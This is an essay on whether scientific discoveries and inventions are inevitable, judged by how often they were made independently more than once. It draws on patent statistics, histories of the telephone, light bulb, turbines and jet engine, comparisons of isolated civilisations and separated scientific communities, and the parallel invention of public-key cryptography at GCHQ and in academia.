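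But an interference happens only when both inventors file, their claims overlap, and neither gives way early. Inventors who find that someone has beaten them have good reason to drop or rewrite their applications. Clancy therefore looks instead at applications that the patent office rejected because the idea was not new. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later used about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting someone else's application. Many of those applicants probably narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. In a separate sample, examiners rejected 56 per cent of applications at some point for lack of novelty, but only 32 per cent of applications failed in the end, so at most about 57 per cent of those rejected for novelty failed. Applying that share to the 14 per cent suggests that at most about 8 per cent of patents stopped someone else's application for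 good.

Eight per cent over a decade is 400 times the interference rate, though both figures come from the same patent office. The higher figure probably includes people who saw an existing patent and tried to design around it, but it leaves out anyone who searched the records, found the patent and gave up. Patent data can't show how common duplication is to within a factor of ten, but they make it hard to believe that most patented inventions have a second inventor close behind.

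### What happens if the first inventor gives up

Duplication rates may show what would have happened without the first inventor. In a rough calculation, Clancy assumes that if a researcher abandons an idea, the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, about the same as the risk that someone else publishes a researcher's project first. The chance that nobody has published the idea after twenty years is then 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the 2 to 3 per cent risk applies to a project that takes two years rather than one, the chance rises to 74 to 82 per cent.

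The calculation treats the yearly chance as fixed, although new knowledge could make an idea easier to find, or a change of fashion could draw people away from it. It also assumes that no extra people take up an idea when others abandon it. The mathematician Hadamard, one of Merton's examples, dropped a problem because others were already working on it, and he might well have carried on if they had stopped. The risk of being anticipated reflects only the rivals who kept working, so it probably understates how many people would take up a problem that nobody else was working on.

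The most important assumption is that every idea has the same chance of being found in a given year. Hill and Stein found that more scientists work on the proteins that look most important before the work begins. The busiest group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer collected 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. More valuable patents are also more likely to block a later application. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, instead of 2 or 3 per cent, there is only a 12 per cent chance that nobody will have found it after twenty years.

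Suppose that a fifth of ideas have this 10 per cent chance and the rest have about 0.6 per cent, for an average of 2.5 per cent. After twenty years, 12 per cent of the promising ideas and 88 per cent of the others would be missing, or 73 per cent of all ideas. If every idea had the average chance, 60 per cent would be missing. Most discoveries could therefore be more contingent than the average rate suggests, while the ones that looked promising were fairly safe. Clancy similarly thinks that the trunk of human knowledge is robust but its branches and twigs are not. He worries most about ideas that nobody expected to be important, because few people will have been looking for them.

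### Major inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, looked only at important inventions and found far more duplication. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he selected about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each one for other inventors.

Potter counted an earlier description if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor-like device qualifies, though he probably never built one and the materials of the time would almost certainly have kept it from working. Potter also counted serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's effort to make ammonia under high pressure with a metal catalyst, which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later managed. His strictest category includes only successes and near-successes,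 such as Frank Whittle's and Hans von Ohain's jet engines.

Of the 190 inventions, 105 (about 55 per cent) involved more than one effort of some kind, and 72 (38 per cent) involved more than one success or near-success. The rate was about the same for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions, and it changed little over the period. Potter concludes that the ideas behind inventions are often obvious in some sense, either because many people see the same uses for a new possibility such as electricity, or because many people want to solve the same problem. For example, rust is an expensive problem, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

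Importance explains part of the gap between Potter's 38 per cent and Hill and Stein's 2.9 per cent, and selection probably explains much of the rest. Historians have studied the background of the telegraph in great detail, and lawyers have good reason to look for earlier inventors when a patent is valuable. Hardly anyone looks this closely at a minor improvement to a pump. Potter admits that he couldn't easily repeat the exercise for lesser inventions, because most of them never get a written history.

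Potter also covers a much longer period and is looser about what counts as the same invention. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse started work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing about Salvá's. Potter counts them as a multiple. Hill and Stein could not have found such a pair, because once a protein structure is published, nobody is likely to spend years solving it again without knowing.

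His test of independence is fairly lenient too. He leaves out Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But he doesn't exclude inventors just for having heard of other efforts, and he generally accepts historians' judgement that two efforts were independent. A stricter test would give a lower count, but it would have to exclude about 65 of the 72 cases to bring the rate down to that of the proteins.

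Even Potter's figures do not show that inventions are inevitable under the Poisson model. For 72 out of 190 inventions to have more than one success, μ would have to be about 0.89, close to the 0.85 from Merton's list. The model then implies that people missed about 130 inventions of similar importance. This estimate is no more reliable than the 43 per cent for Merton's discoveries, because patents and news could have stopped other inventors in the same way. But a 38 per cent rate of duplication is compatible with many missed inventions.

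Potter thinks his results make Clancy's worry about unexpectedly important ideas less serious. His list includes inventions whose value became clear only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't calculate the rate for those inventions separately. The list also can't include important ideas that everyone has overlooked, because Wikipedia has no entries for them.

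### Inventions that came late

Inventions that arrived long after they were technically possible are the closest thing to a record of overlooked ideas. The maser, for example, amplifies microwaves by stimulating molecules to release energy, an effect that Einstein described in 1917. Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University had one working 37 years later, in 1954. If the chance of inventing it had been 10 per cent each year, the chance of waiting that long would have been only about 2 per cent.

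For most of that time, the yearly chance of invention must have been much lower. It rose quickly in the early 1950s, when Nikolay Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov in Moscow were working out the same device. By then, wartime radar research had given many physicists experience with microwaves and the equipment to produce them. The maser is therefore both a late invention and a multiple. It looks inevitable if we consider only the 1950s, even though nobody was pursuing the idea in 1940.

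Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, used wire teeth to pull cotton fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds. It needed wood, wire, a brush and a crank, all of which craftsmen had been able to make for centuries. Demand for such a machine grew only in the late eighteenth century, when British spinning mills began to use enormous amounts of cotton, because the short-fibred variety that grew across most of the American South was very slow to clean by hand. Hodgen Holmes patented a gin with saw blades in 1796, although people dispute how much he owed to Whitney.

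Barnett and colleagues claim that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, someone soon makes it. If the prerequisites are only knowledge and materials, the maser and the cotton gin are counterexamples. A determinist can add that enough people must also want the invention and have a reason to work on it, and the histories of both inventions support that. Merton included attention among his conditions for the same reason, and he granted that the conditions under which a discovery becomes inevitable were "still poorly identified".

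Adding demand as a condition makes the claim more plausible but weaker. Demand for the gin depended on British mills, American land and enslaved labour, none of which follows from knowing how to bend wire. It is also too easy to find the missing condition afterwards, as with Ogburn's wheel. In fairness to determinists, people choose these examples because the inventions came late. A proper test would estimate when each of Potter's 190 inventions first became feasible and then measure how long it took to arrive, but estimating feasibility would involve a lot of guesswork.

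## Whether the discoveries on the lists were the same

Since the 1950s, historians have objected that many entries on the lists group discoveries that look the same only in hindsight. Someone has to decide whether two people found the same thing, and that person usually knows what came later. Price's imaginary orchard requires no such judgment, because it is clear whether two men have grabbed the same apple.

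### Twelve versions of energy conservation

The conservation of energy is the principle that energy can change form but the total stays the same. In 1959 the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn published the best-known study of it as a multiple. He identified twelve men who, mostly in the 1830s and 1840s, grasped some essential part of the principle more or less independently. He argued that they had not all discovered the same thing.

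Four of the twelve discoverers, including the German physician Julius Robert Mayer and the English brewer James Joule, stated a general principle of conservation and supported it with figures. Four others, including the French engineer Sadi Carnot, concluded that heat and work can be exchanged at a fixed rate. The last four, including Michael Faraday and the Welsh physicist William Grove, held that the forces of nature are all forms of one force, but did not measure what was conserved.

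*The Conservation of Energy*, a chapter from a general history of science, gives an idea of how different these claims were. In 1824 Carnot believed that heat was a fluid, which drove an engine by passing from a hot place to a cold one, much as water drives a mill by falling. He thought the engine used none of it up. This contradicts the conservation of energy, since an engine turns some of its heat into work, and only Carnot's unpublished notes show that he later changed his mind. Grove had a demonstration in which light fell on a photographic plate and set off chemical action, which produced an electric current and then magnetism, heat and motion. It showed that one force could produce another, but not how much. Joule measured how much. He let falling weights turn a paddle in a container of water, and calculated that 890 pounds falling one foot would warm a pound of water by one degree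 Fahrenheit. (The modern figure is about 778.)

Kuhn concluded that the pieces of the principle had appeared at about the same time and that physicists soon put them together. He traced the cluster to three influences. The first two were interest in engines and the growing number of known ways to convert one force into another, such as the battery and the electric motor. The third was *Naturphilosophie*, a Romantic philosophy, popular in the German-speaking countries, that treated nature as a single whole. Engines and conversion processes are the kind of accumulated knowledge that Ogburn and Thomas had in mind, but *Naturphilosophie* was a philosophical fashion that could easily never have arisen in Europe. If Kuhn was right about its influence, part of the cluster was contingent.

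A 2026 conference paper, *Kuhn Revisited*, widens the group from twelve to twenty, and its explanation puts more weight on the belief that heat is a motion of molecules, which allowed physicists to apply existing mechanics to it. The paper also reports that nearly all of the twenty had been in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and that Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians have realised. If the twenty knew this much about one another, this entry is weaker evidence than Kuhn's twelve seemed to be, even though the eight extra names would make it look more impressive on a list of multiples.

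Some pairs match much more closely. In 1874 the chemists Joseph Le Bel and Jacobus van 't Hoff each proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Anyone reading both papers at the time could see the resemblance, so it doesn't depend on a reinterpretation made decades later. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, one philosopher has used this case to argue that a discovery becomes irresistible once enough data are available, while others might attribute such coincidences to shared social conditions. Le Bel and van 't Hoff had worked in the same Paris laboratory, so it is hard to say which explanation the case supports.

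### How Mendel became a discoverer

The sociologist Augustine Brannigan, who later proposed one of the statistical models of multiples, took the objection further. In his attributional account, a finding becomes a discovery when a community later treats it as one. Wilson (2017), in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, describes discovery in this sense as "an honorific label awarded after the event". According to Wilson, Brannigan thought that simultaneous discovery was a polemical idea that had been useful to people who explained science by culture, and that it relied on a vague notion of simultaneity.

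His main example was Mendel. *The Reification of Mendel* (Brannigan, 1979) showed that several botanists had cited Mendel's paper on peas before 1900, contrary to the usual story that he founded genetics in the 1860s and was ignored until three botanists rediscovered his laws in 1900. Wilhelm Focke's 1881 book on plant hybrids cited the paper fifteen times. Focke even reported that Mendel believed he had found constant numerical proportions among his hybrids, but drew no conclusions from this. He read the paper as one more study of plant hybrids. Brannigan thinks Mendel saw it in much the same way, as a contribution to an old debate about whether crossing could produce new species.

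In 1900 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries announced the law now named after Mendel in a short French paper that did not mention him. Carl Correns, who had been getting the same results in Germany, received a copy on 21 April and had his own paper ready by the next evening. De Vries had published first, but Correns called the result "Mendel's Law", which gave priority to Mendel rather than to either of them. Correns also remarked on the "strange coincidence" that de Vries used Mendel's own terms, dominant and recessive. In England, William Bateson then used Mendel's work against rivals who thought evolution proceeded by small, continuous variations. De Vries never thought the law very important. He told Bateson it was an exception to the general rule of crossing, and he later refused to sign a petition for a memorial to Mendel.

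Brannigan's account convincingly explains how Mendel got onto the lists, but it explains the numbers less well. De Vries found that about a quarter of second-generation plants, including poppies, reverted to the recessive trait, as Mendel had found in peas, and a priority dispute cannot explain that ratio. Some historians suspect that de Vries had read Mendel earlier than he admitted, but Brannigan accepts that Correns and the third botanist, Erich von Tschermak, noticed the ratios independently. The ratio therefore looks like a real multiple. Biologists in 1900 interpreted it quite differently from Mendel, and they could have interpreted it in yet another way.

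### Turbines and jet engines

Machines should be easier to compare than theories because people can take them apart. In a 1978 study of steam turbines and Pelton water wheels, the historian Edward Constant drew attention to how diverse technological multiples can be.

A steam turbine turns a shaft by directing steam against blades. In the 1880s and 1890s, four men developed successful turbines of quite different designs: Gustaf de Laval in Sweden, Charles Parsons in England, Auguste Rateau in France and Charles Curtis in the United States. All four had to deal with the steam's high speed. If steam leaves a nozzle at 1,200 metres per second, a simple wheel takes the most energy from the jet when its blades move at about half that speed. A wheel 20 centimetres across would then have to turn about 57,000 times a minute.

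De Laval let his turbine's wheel spin very fast and used gears to slow down the output. Rateau let the steam expand in steps, with a wheel after each one. The speed of a jet varies with the square root of the energy released, so sixteen equal steps reduce it to a quarter. Parsons also used many steps, but in his turbine the steam expanded in the moving blades as well as the fixed ones. Curtis let the steam reach a high speed and then passed it through several rows of moving blades, each of which slowed it. These are one invention if it is defined as using steam to turn a shaft without pistons, but four if the definition includes the design of the blades.

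But the differences are imperfect evidence of an open choice, because Parsons's patents gave Rateau and Curtis a reason to do something else. Both men worked in the 1890s, when Parsons's turbines were already driving electric generators, and they almost certainly knew of him.

The versions of the Pelton wheel were more alike. In this kind of wheel, a high-pressure jet of water strikes cup-shaped buckets around the rim. Several mechanics in California made such wheels in the 1870s, before Lester Pelton patented his in 1880. They were building for the same gold mines and using the same steep streams, so the resemblance is not very surprising.

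Constant also wrote about co-evolution, in which a machine develops along with the larger system that uses it. Electric power is an example. *Steam Revolution* (2024), a history of the turbine, describes the Niagara Falls power company, which by 1904 had two powerhouses with a total capacity of 110,000 horsepower. Its water turbines drove generators of 5,000 horsepower each. Generators need fast, steady rotation, which turbines supply better than piston engines do. Once power companies were buying generators of this size, turbine builders in different countries had to satisfy very similar customers, which may have made their machines more alike.

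Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937, and Potter put them in his strictest category of multiples. Giffard (2016) gives the two men a minor role in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*. She argues that the important work took place in the aircraft engine industry, where firms such as Rolls-Royce already had the machines, methods and engineers to turn an idea into an engine an air force could use.

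Each country also wanted something different. Germany produced the most jet engines, largely as replacements for more expensive piston engines. It was short of strategic metals, so its firms designed engines that unskilled workers could build, and used thousands of slave labourers to build them. Britain produced relatively few but finished the war with an unrivalled range of designs. The United States bought a British design and concentrated on preparing an industry for after the war. Giffard argues that even the pairing of Whittle and von Ohain is partly a product of post-war politics, because British politicians hoped that a national hero would help exports and the German industry wanted to distance itself from its Nazi past.

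Even so, two teams independently built working turbojets in 1937. We can infer from this that one man's death would not have prevented the jet engine, but not which engines the three countries would build or why.

### The light bulb and the telephone

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley (2011) made one of the strongest modern claims for multiples. He wrote that almost every significant new technology was invented at nearly the same time by two or more teams working independently. He gave four reasons. New demand reaches many inventors at once, and so does a sudden fall in the price of a material or component. Inventors also build on the same earlier steps, and the laws of physics allow only certain solutions. He added that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers, though this is a share of lawsuits,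 not of inventions.

Lemley was interested in patents, because giving the first inventor a monopoly is harder to justify if someone else would soon have made the invention anyway. He suggested that patents might still be worthwhile because they make inventors race. Shaver (2012), in *Illuminating Innovation*, found that this racing model fits Edison's experience with the light bulb fairly well. Racing is an awkward explanation for a determinist, however, because people in a race usually know that they have rivals and roughly what they are racing to invent, and because it makes the speed of invention depend partly on patent law.

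Lemley wrote that William Sawyer and Albon Man had invented and patented the light bulb, and that Edison's contribution was a better filament made of bamboo. Howells and Katznelson (2011), in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"*, replied that the court case Lemley cited had gone in Edison's favour and that the courts had found the Sawyer and Man patent invalid. Edison's lamps lasted about a hundred times as long as Sawyer and Man's, which lasted only a few hours. Sawyer and Man also did not have Edison's high-resistance filament, according to the patent law blog IPBiz (2016).

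Whether electric lighting would be profitable depended on the lamp's resistance. Power equals the square of the current multiplied by the resistance, so a 100-watt lamp needs 10 amperes if its resistance is 1 ohm, but only 1 ampere if its resistance is 100 ohms. The power lost in the supply wires also rises with the square of the current, so the 1-ohm lamp wastes a hundred times as much in the same wires. A company could avoid this loss by using much thicker copper wires, but copper was expensive.

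In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley said he had never denied that Edison made a useful contribution. He pointed out that his critics had examined only four of his 33 examples and had not addressed the telegraph or telephone. They had also ignored Joseph Swan, who was developing a carbon lamp in the north of England at the same time as Edison. Swan's work is strong evidence against the claim that Edison had no competitor. The two men's British businesses merged in 1883.

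Howells and Katznelson answered that if four out of four cases contained errors, nobody should trust the other 29. That would be a strong argument if they had picked the four at random. If half of the 33 cases were faulty, four picked at random would all be faulty only about one time in twenty. But critics naturally choose the cases that look weakest, so errors in these four are much weaker evidence about the rest.

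Howells and Katznelson had a stronger point when they accused Lemley of confusing simultaneous invention with sequential improvement. In his response, Lemley defended the claim that major inventions were often one or the other. IPBiz's *More on "myths" surrounding simultaneous independent invention* (2017) quotes a similar defense by the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, who said that Edison built on other people's ideas much more than the public thinks. No doubt he did, but this doesn't make him replaceable. If ten people each add one step to an invention, all ten may have been necessary. To show that one of them wasn't, we would need to find someone else who took the same step.

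The telephone is a better case for Lemley. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for his patent and Elisha Gray filed a caveat, a notice that he was working on the same thing. Bell did not get his telephone to work until March. Lemley notes that Philipp Reis had made a transmitter in 1860 and that Edison was also experimenting with currents that varied with the voice. Gray's planned transmitter moved a wire up and down in a liquid, whereas Bell's patent drawing showed a membrane moving near an electromagnet. The devices differed, but both used the same principle, an electric current that rises and falls in the same pattern as the sound.

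Howells and Katznelson would use precise patent claims to decide whether two inventions are the same. The telephone shows why this doesn't work very well. Bell claimed any apparatus that transmits sound by means of a current that varies in the same way as the sound, which is broad enough to include Gray's transmitter. If he had claimed only his membrane and magnet, Gray's telephone would have counted as a different invention. The result therefore depends partly on how broadly a lawyer drafted the claim. Howells and Katznelson also cite the rarity of patent interferences, but interferences miss many duplicate inventions.

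### One lamp at three levels of description

Edison's lamp patent is also useful evidence for the determinist. Its second claim had four elements: a carbon filament, an all-glass container, wires passing through the glass, and a vacuum inside. Katznelson and Howells's *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent* found that applications for lamp patents surged after the courts upheld Edison's patent in 1891 and 1892. Many of the new lamps got around it by changing one element. Some had a removable stopper, some had no wires through the glass, some contained gas, and some used a filament that was not carbon. According to IPBiz's *How badly Jaffe and Lerner misunderstood the light bulb story* (2007), Westinghouse switched quickly to stopper lamps and made them until Edison's patent expired.

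A determinist can reply that the lamps were similar enough. They differed in ways that mattered to judges, but they did the same job, and most customers did not care how the wires entered the bulb. This is a good reply about the form of the lamp, but it doesn't show that Edison was unnecessary, because the people who designed these lamps had his patent to consult.

The number of people who invented the light bulb depends on how "light bulb" is defined. The table shows how many had invented it by the end of 1879.

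| What counts as the invention | Who made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Electric light from a glowing conductor in a bulb | Edison and the 23 earlier inventors Kelly mentions | 24 |
| The same, with carbon in the high vacuum that new mercury pumps allowed | Swan and Edison | 2 |
| The same, with a thin carbon filament of high resistance | Edison | 1 |

The top row leaves little doubt that someone would have thought of electric light without Edison. It is much weaker evidence about when people would have had lamps worth buying, because these inventors were spread over several decades and most of their lamps failed. If anything, the list shows that a usable product can come long after the idea.

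The middle row is better evidence about timing. Swan was so close that without Edison, a practical lamp would probably have arrived a few years later at most. But high resistance matters to whether companies would have begun lighting whole districts from central power stations when they did, and at the end of 1879 only Edison had a high-resistance lamp. Swan was using thin filaments about a year later, but Edison's lamp was famous by then, so it is impossible to know whether Swan would have made the change on his own.

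In *The interaction of design hierarchies and market concepts in technological evolution*, Clark (1985) argued from the history of cars and semiconductors that design decisions form a hierarchy. A car builder who chooses petrol over steam then has to work out how to ignite the fuel, a problem that steam car builders don't face in the same way. Designers can therefore agree on the large decisions and differ on the small ones, as the turbine builders did. Anyone who counts multiples has to pick a level in this hierarchy, as Li and colleagues did when they treated papers that displaced the same earlier work as equivalent.

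How finely an invention should be described depends on the claim. A coarse description is enough to argue that somebody would have met a need, or that the inventor was replaceable in meeting it, as long as one counts only inventions that met it. A claim about timing needs a description that includes whatever made the invention useful, such as a lamp's lifetime or resistance. Claims about form need the finest description, and the lists are little help with them because their compilers usually matched inventions by ignoring differences of form. At every level of description, what people do with an invention is a separate question, as the jet engine shows. A determinist who counts 24 light bulbs and concludes that the lamp had to look like Edison's is drawing a conclusion about form from a coarse description. A constructivist makes the reverse mistake by taking Westinghouse's stoppers, a difference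 of form, as evidence that the world might have gone without electric light.

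## What separated communities invented

Most of the inventors discussed so far could have heard of one another. Le Bel and van 't Hoff had worked in the same Paris laboratory, and Westinghouse's engineers had Edison's patent to work from. If two communities have no contact and both have the same invention, each must have made it independently. Most multiples lack that independence. If the isolation lasts long enough, comparing the communities can also show whether people with a different language, religion and stock of knowledge would have reached the same result, which the case of Newton and Leibniz could not.

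Isolation that long is rare. Shorter separations are more common, but both communities keep everything they learned before they separated.

### The Americas and Eurasia before 1492

People reached the Americas from Siberia more than 14,000 years ago. They brought no crops, because nobody was farming yet. Rising seas later covered the land they had crossed, but people continued to cross the Bering Strait, Norse sailors settled briefly in Newfoundland around AD 1000, and Polynesians probably reached South America a little later. Archaeologists have found no sign that any of these later visitors brought farming, cities or writing. The dates below are approximate.

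| | Western Asia | Mexico and Central America | Andes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crops | 9000 BC | 8000 BC | 8000 BC |
| First cities | 3500 BC | 500 BC | 2600 BC |
| Writing | 3200 BC | 300 BC or earlier | none |
| Bronze | 3000 BC | AD 1200 | AD 900 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3500 BC | none | none |
| Smelted iron in common use | 1000 BC | none | none |

The top half of the table is the best evidence determinists have. Two populations separated since the Ice Age both took up farming and then built cities with temples, rulers and taxes. Some of the similarities are specific. Maya writing, like Sumerian, combined signs for whole words with signs for syllables. Both the Maya and the Babylonians wrote numbers in a place-value system with a zero, though the Maya counted in twenties and the Babylonians in sixties.

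The order of inventions varied a good deal between continents, although Kelly claims in *Progression of the Inevitable* that it converged on a set sequence. In western Asia people settled in villages before they farmed, while in Mexico they grew crops for thousands of years before living in permanent villages. The builders of Caral, an early Peruvian city, had no pottery, but hunter-gatherers in East Asia made pots thousands of years before anyone there farmed. One invention's dependence on another could explain most of the patterns that did hold, such as farming coming before cities.

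Environment explains much of the bottom half of the table. Horses had died out in the Americas by about 10,000 years ago, and there were no cattle. The llama can carry about 30 kilograms but is no use for pulling a cart. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels and axles, so Ogburn was wrong to think that people had the wheel in only one part of the world. But people in the Americas did not use it for transport. A handcart needs no animal, though, and would have been useful for building pyramids. Its absence may be due to chance, or people may have been slow to think of it. Europeans had carts for more than 4,000 years before wheelbarrows became common there.

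Iron looks more like a matter of time. In western Asia about 4,000 years passed between the first smelting of copper and the common use of iron. Andean metalworkers seem to have begun smelting copper in the first millennium BC, so they had at most about 2,500 years before the Spanish arrived in 1532. They might have got there eventually. But people in much of sub-Saharan Africa worked iron without going through a bronze age first, which makes it risky to treat one region's timetable as the normal one. (Archaeologists disagree about whether Africans invented iron smelting or learned it from elsewhere.)

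The absence of writing in the Andes is the best candidate for an outcome due to chance. The Inca governed some ten million people using knotted cords, which recorded numbers and possibly more. Mountain terrain doesn't prevent writing, and the Inca state had at least as much to keep track of as the first Sumerian cities. The Inca met a similar need with a different device, much as Gilfillan would have expected.

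All this rests on very few cases. Mexico and the Andes were not fully separate, since maize spread south and metalworking spread north. China developed writing around 1200 BC, probably on its own, but had already received wheat from the west. New Guineans farmed for thousands of years without building cities. Australians lived almost entirely apart for about 50,000 years and, on the usual definitions, had neither farming nor cities nor writing. A determinist may be right to attribute this to Australia's plants and climate, but then the claim is only that cities appear where conditions suit them. Without the awkward cases, about two remain. An invention with only an even chance of appearing in any one region would still appear in both a quarter of the time.

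Humans lived for well over 200,000 years without farming, and then people in several parts of the world took it up within a few thousand years of the end of the Ice Age. They could not have copied one another, but the climate had changed for all of them, and that may have mattered more than any idea.

### Scientists separated by war and politics

Twentieth-century separations were much shorter, but they left records that economists can count. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the First World War, which split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500. Allied scientists then boycotted their German colleagues until 1926, and no German mathematicians attended the international congresses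 of 1920 and 1924.

Iaria and colleagues examined papers in 160 leading journals and counted references to research from the previous five years. They report that after 1914 the share of references to the enemy camp fell by 85 per cent of its pre-war level. This figure measures the fall relative to the share of references to home research, which was rising, so it overstates the fall in the enemy share itself. For the most-cited 1 per cent of research, the same calculation gives a fall of 131 per cent, although a share cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. The shares for home, friendly and enemy countries add up to about one, so the estimates imply that the enemy share roughly halved, from about 26 per cent to about 13 per cent.

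Scientists on each side kept citing the other side's pre-war work about as much as before, relative to their own side's. Iaria and colleagues reasonably conclude that the scientists did not know about the other side's new work, rather than that they refused to cite it.

The two camps also began to work on different things. An algorithm scored how similar papers' titles were in wording. Similarity to papers from the enemy camp fell by half a standard deviation relative to papers from home. Similarity to papers from friendly foreign countries did not fall significantly. Clancy points out that the gap widened steadily during the war, then stopped widening but never fully closed.

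Titles show what people worked on, which the war itself may have changed, but not whether two camps facing the same problem would have solved it differently. The output figures are more informative. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, and after 1914 they published about 30 per cent fewer papers than one would expect from the record of American biologists, who had relied on American research. If the missing German results had been easy to rediscover, losing access to them should not have reduced the biochemists' output so much, although a few years is a short time to replace them.

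The Cold War separation lasted longer. In 1936 the Soviet press accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of, among other things, saving his best results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians afterwards published almost entirely in Russian, and the authorities opened the letters they sent abroad. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted Soviet and American papers by field for 1984 to 1989. Soviet mathematicians published about a third as many papers as Americans overall, and the ratio would have been about the same in each field if the two countries had had the same interests. Instead, there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

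Some of this had political or economic causes. The Soviet Union had less money for computers, and one American who knew Soviet mathematicians thought they avoided statistics because handling sensitive data was dangerous. But Borjas and Doran give more weight to chance, in particular to who founded a school where. Andrey Kolmogorov attracted gifted students to Moscow for four decades, including Vladimir Arnold, and their subjects were still unusually strong there in the 1980s. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard attracted students to the topology of manifolds, the study of curved spaces of any dimension, and nobody in the Soviet Union matched those students' work.

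When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about a problem that Diaconis had been unable to solve for twenty years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. After contact resumed, the share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet work from before 1990 also rose, by about 40 per cent against the earlier trend, so Americans were finding useful results that had been in print for years.

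Many of those results had been available in English. Translation of Soviet journals began in 1949, but few Americans read the translations. Borjas and Doran quote an example from space research that supports the determinist's case. In 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and the translated reports were already out.

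Counting papers by field shows where mathematicians put their effort, but not how many theorems each side proved without the other. Clancy's low estimate of redundancy would imply that most Soviet results had no American counterpart, but he admits he cannot tell whether that is true.

### Public-key cryptography, in secret and in public

Public-key cryptography, which a secret agency and a group of academics each invented in the 1970s, offers a much closer comparison. Until then, two people exchanging coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, usually by courier. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different key private to decrypt it.

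James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls thinking that secrecy without a shared key was obviously impossible until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. In the report's proposed scheme, the person receiving a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only he could do. Ellis realised that no shared key was needed if the recipient took part in the encryption. By January 1970 he had proved that a method for written messages could exist, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build. His colleagues then spent more than three years looking for a practical method.

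At Stanford, Whitfield Diffie reached the same idea in a different way in May 1975. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988), Diffie traces it to a method of protecting computer passwords and a military system for recognising friendly aircraft. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had been working on part of the problem since the autumn of 1974, when his teacher could not understand his proposal. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman did not know about this work at the time.

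| Result | GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of encryption without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 |
| Key exchange using powers | Malcolm Williamson, autumn 1974, written up August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 |
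| Digital signatures | none before the public work | Diffie, May 1975 |
| Knapsack encryption | none | Merkle and Hellman, from 1976 |

The methods in the second row are nearly identical. Suppose the recipient's secret primes are 5 and 7, and their product, 35, is public. To send the number 2 by Cocks's method, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, which is 18. RSA lets the recipient choose a different power, such as 5, in which case the sender transmits 32. In both methods, anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out which power will turn the transmitted number back into 2. The primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, so an eavesdropper who knows only their product cannot find them. Ellis calls the differences between the two methods superficial, since Cocks's is a special case of RSA.

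In key exchange, two people start from the same public number. Each raises it to a secret power, divides by a second public number, and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number received to the same secret power and again takes the remainder. Both get the same result, which they can use as a key. The only difference between Williamson's version and Hellman's was that Hellman's required the second public number to be prime.

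GCHQ discovered encryption with primes before key exchange, while the academics discovered key exchange first. Neither method depends on the other, so either could come first. Both groups had the general idea before they had a practical method, as one would expect.

The evidence of independence is better for Cocks than for Williamson. Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, dates Williamson's key exchange to autumn 1974, but Williamson wrote it up three months after Hellman's discovery, so the earlier date rests on GCHQ's word. That date is believable because in January 1974 Williamson had described a clumsier scheme based on the same mathematics. Some people wondered whether GCHQ had altered the papers it released, but a contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange later compared scans of Ellis's 1970 paper and Cocks's 1973 paper with the released versions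 and found only trivial differences. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented public key cryptography in parallel.

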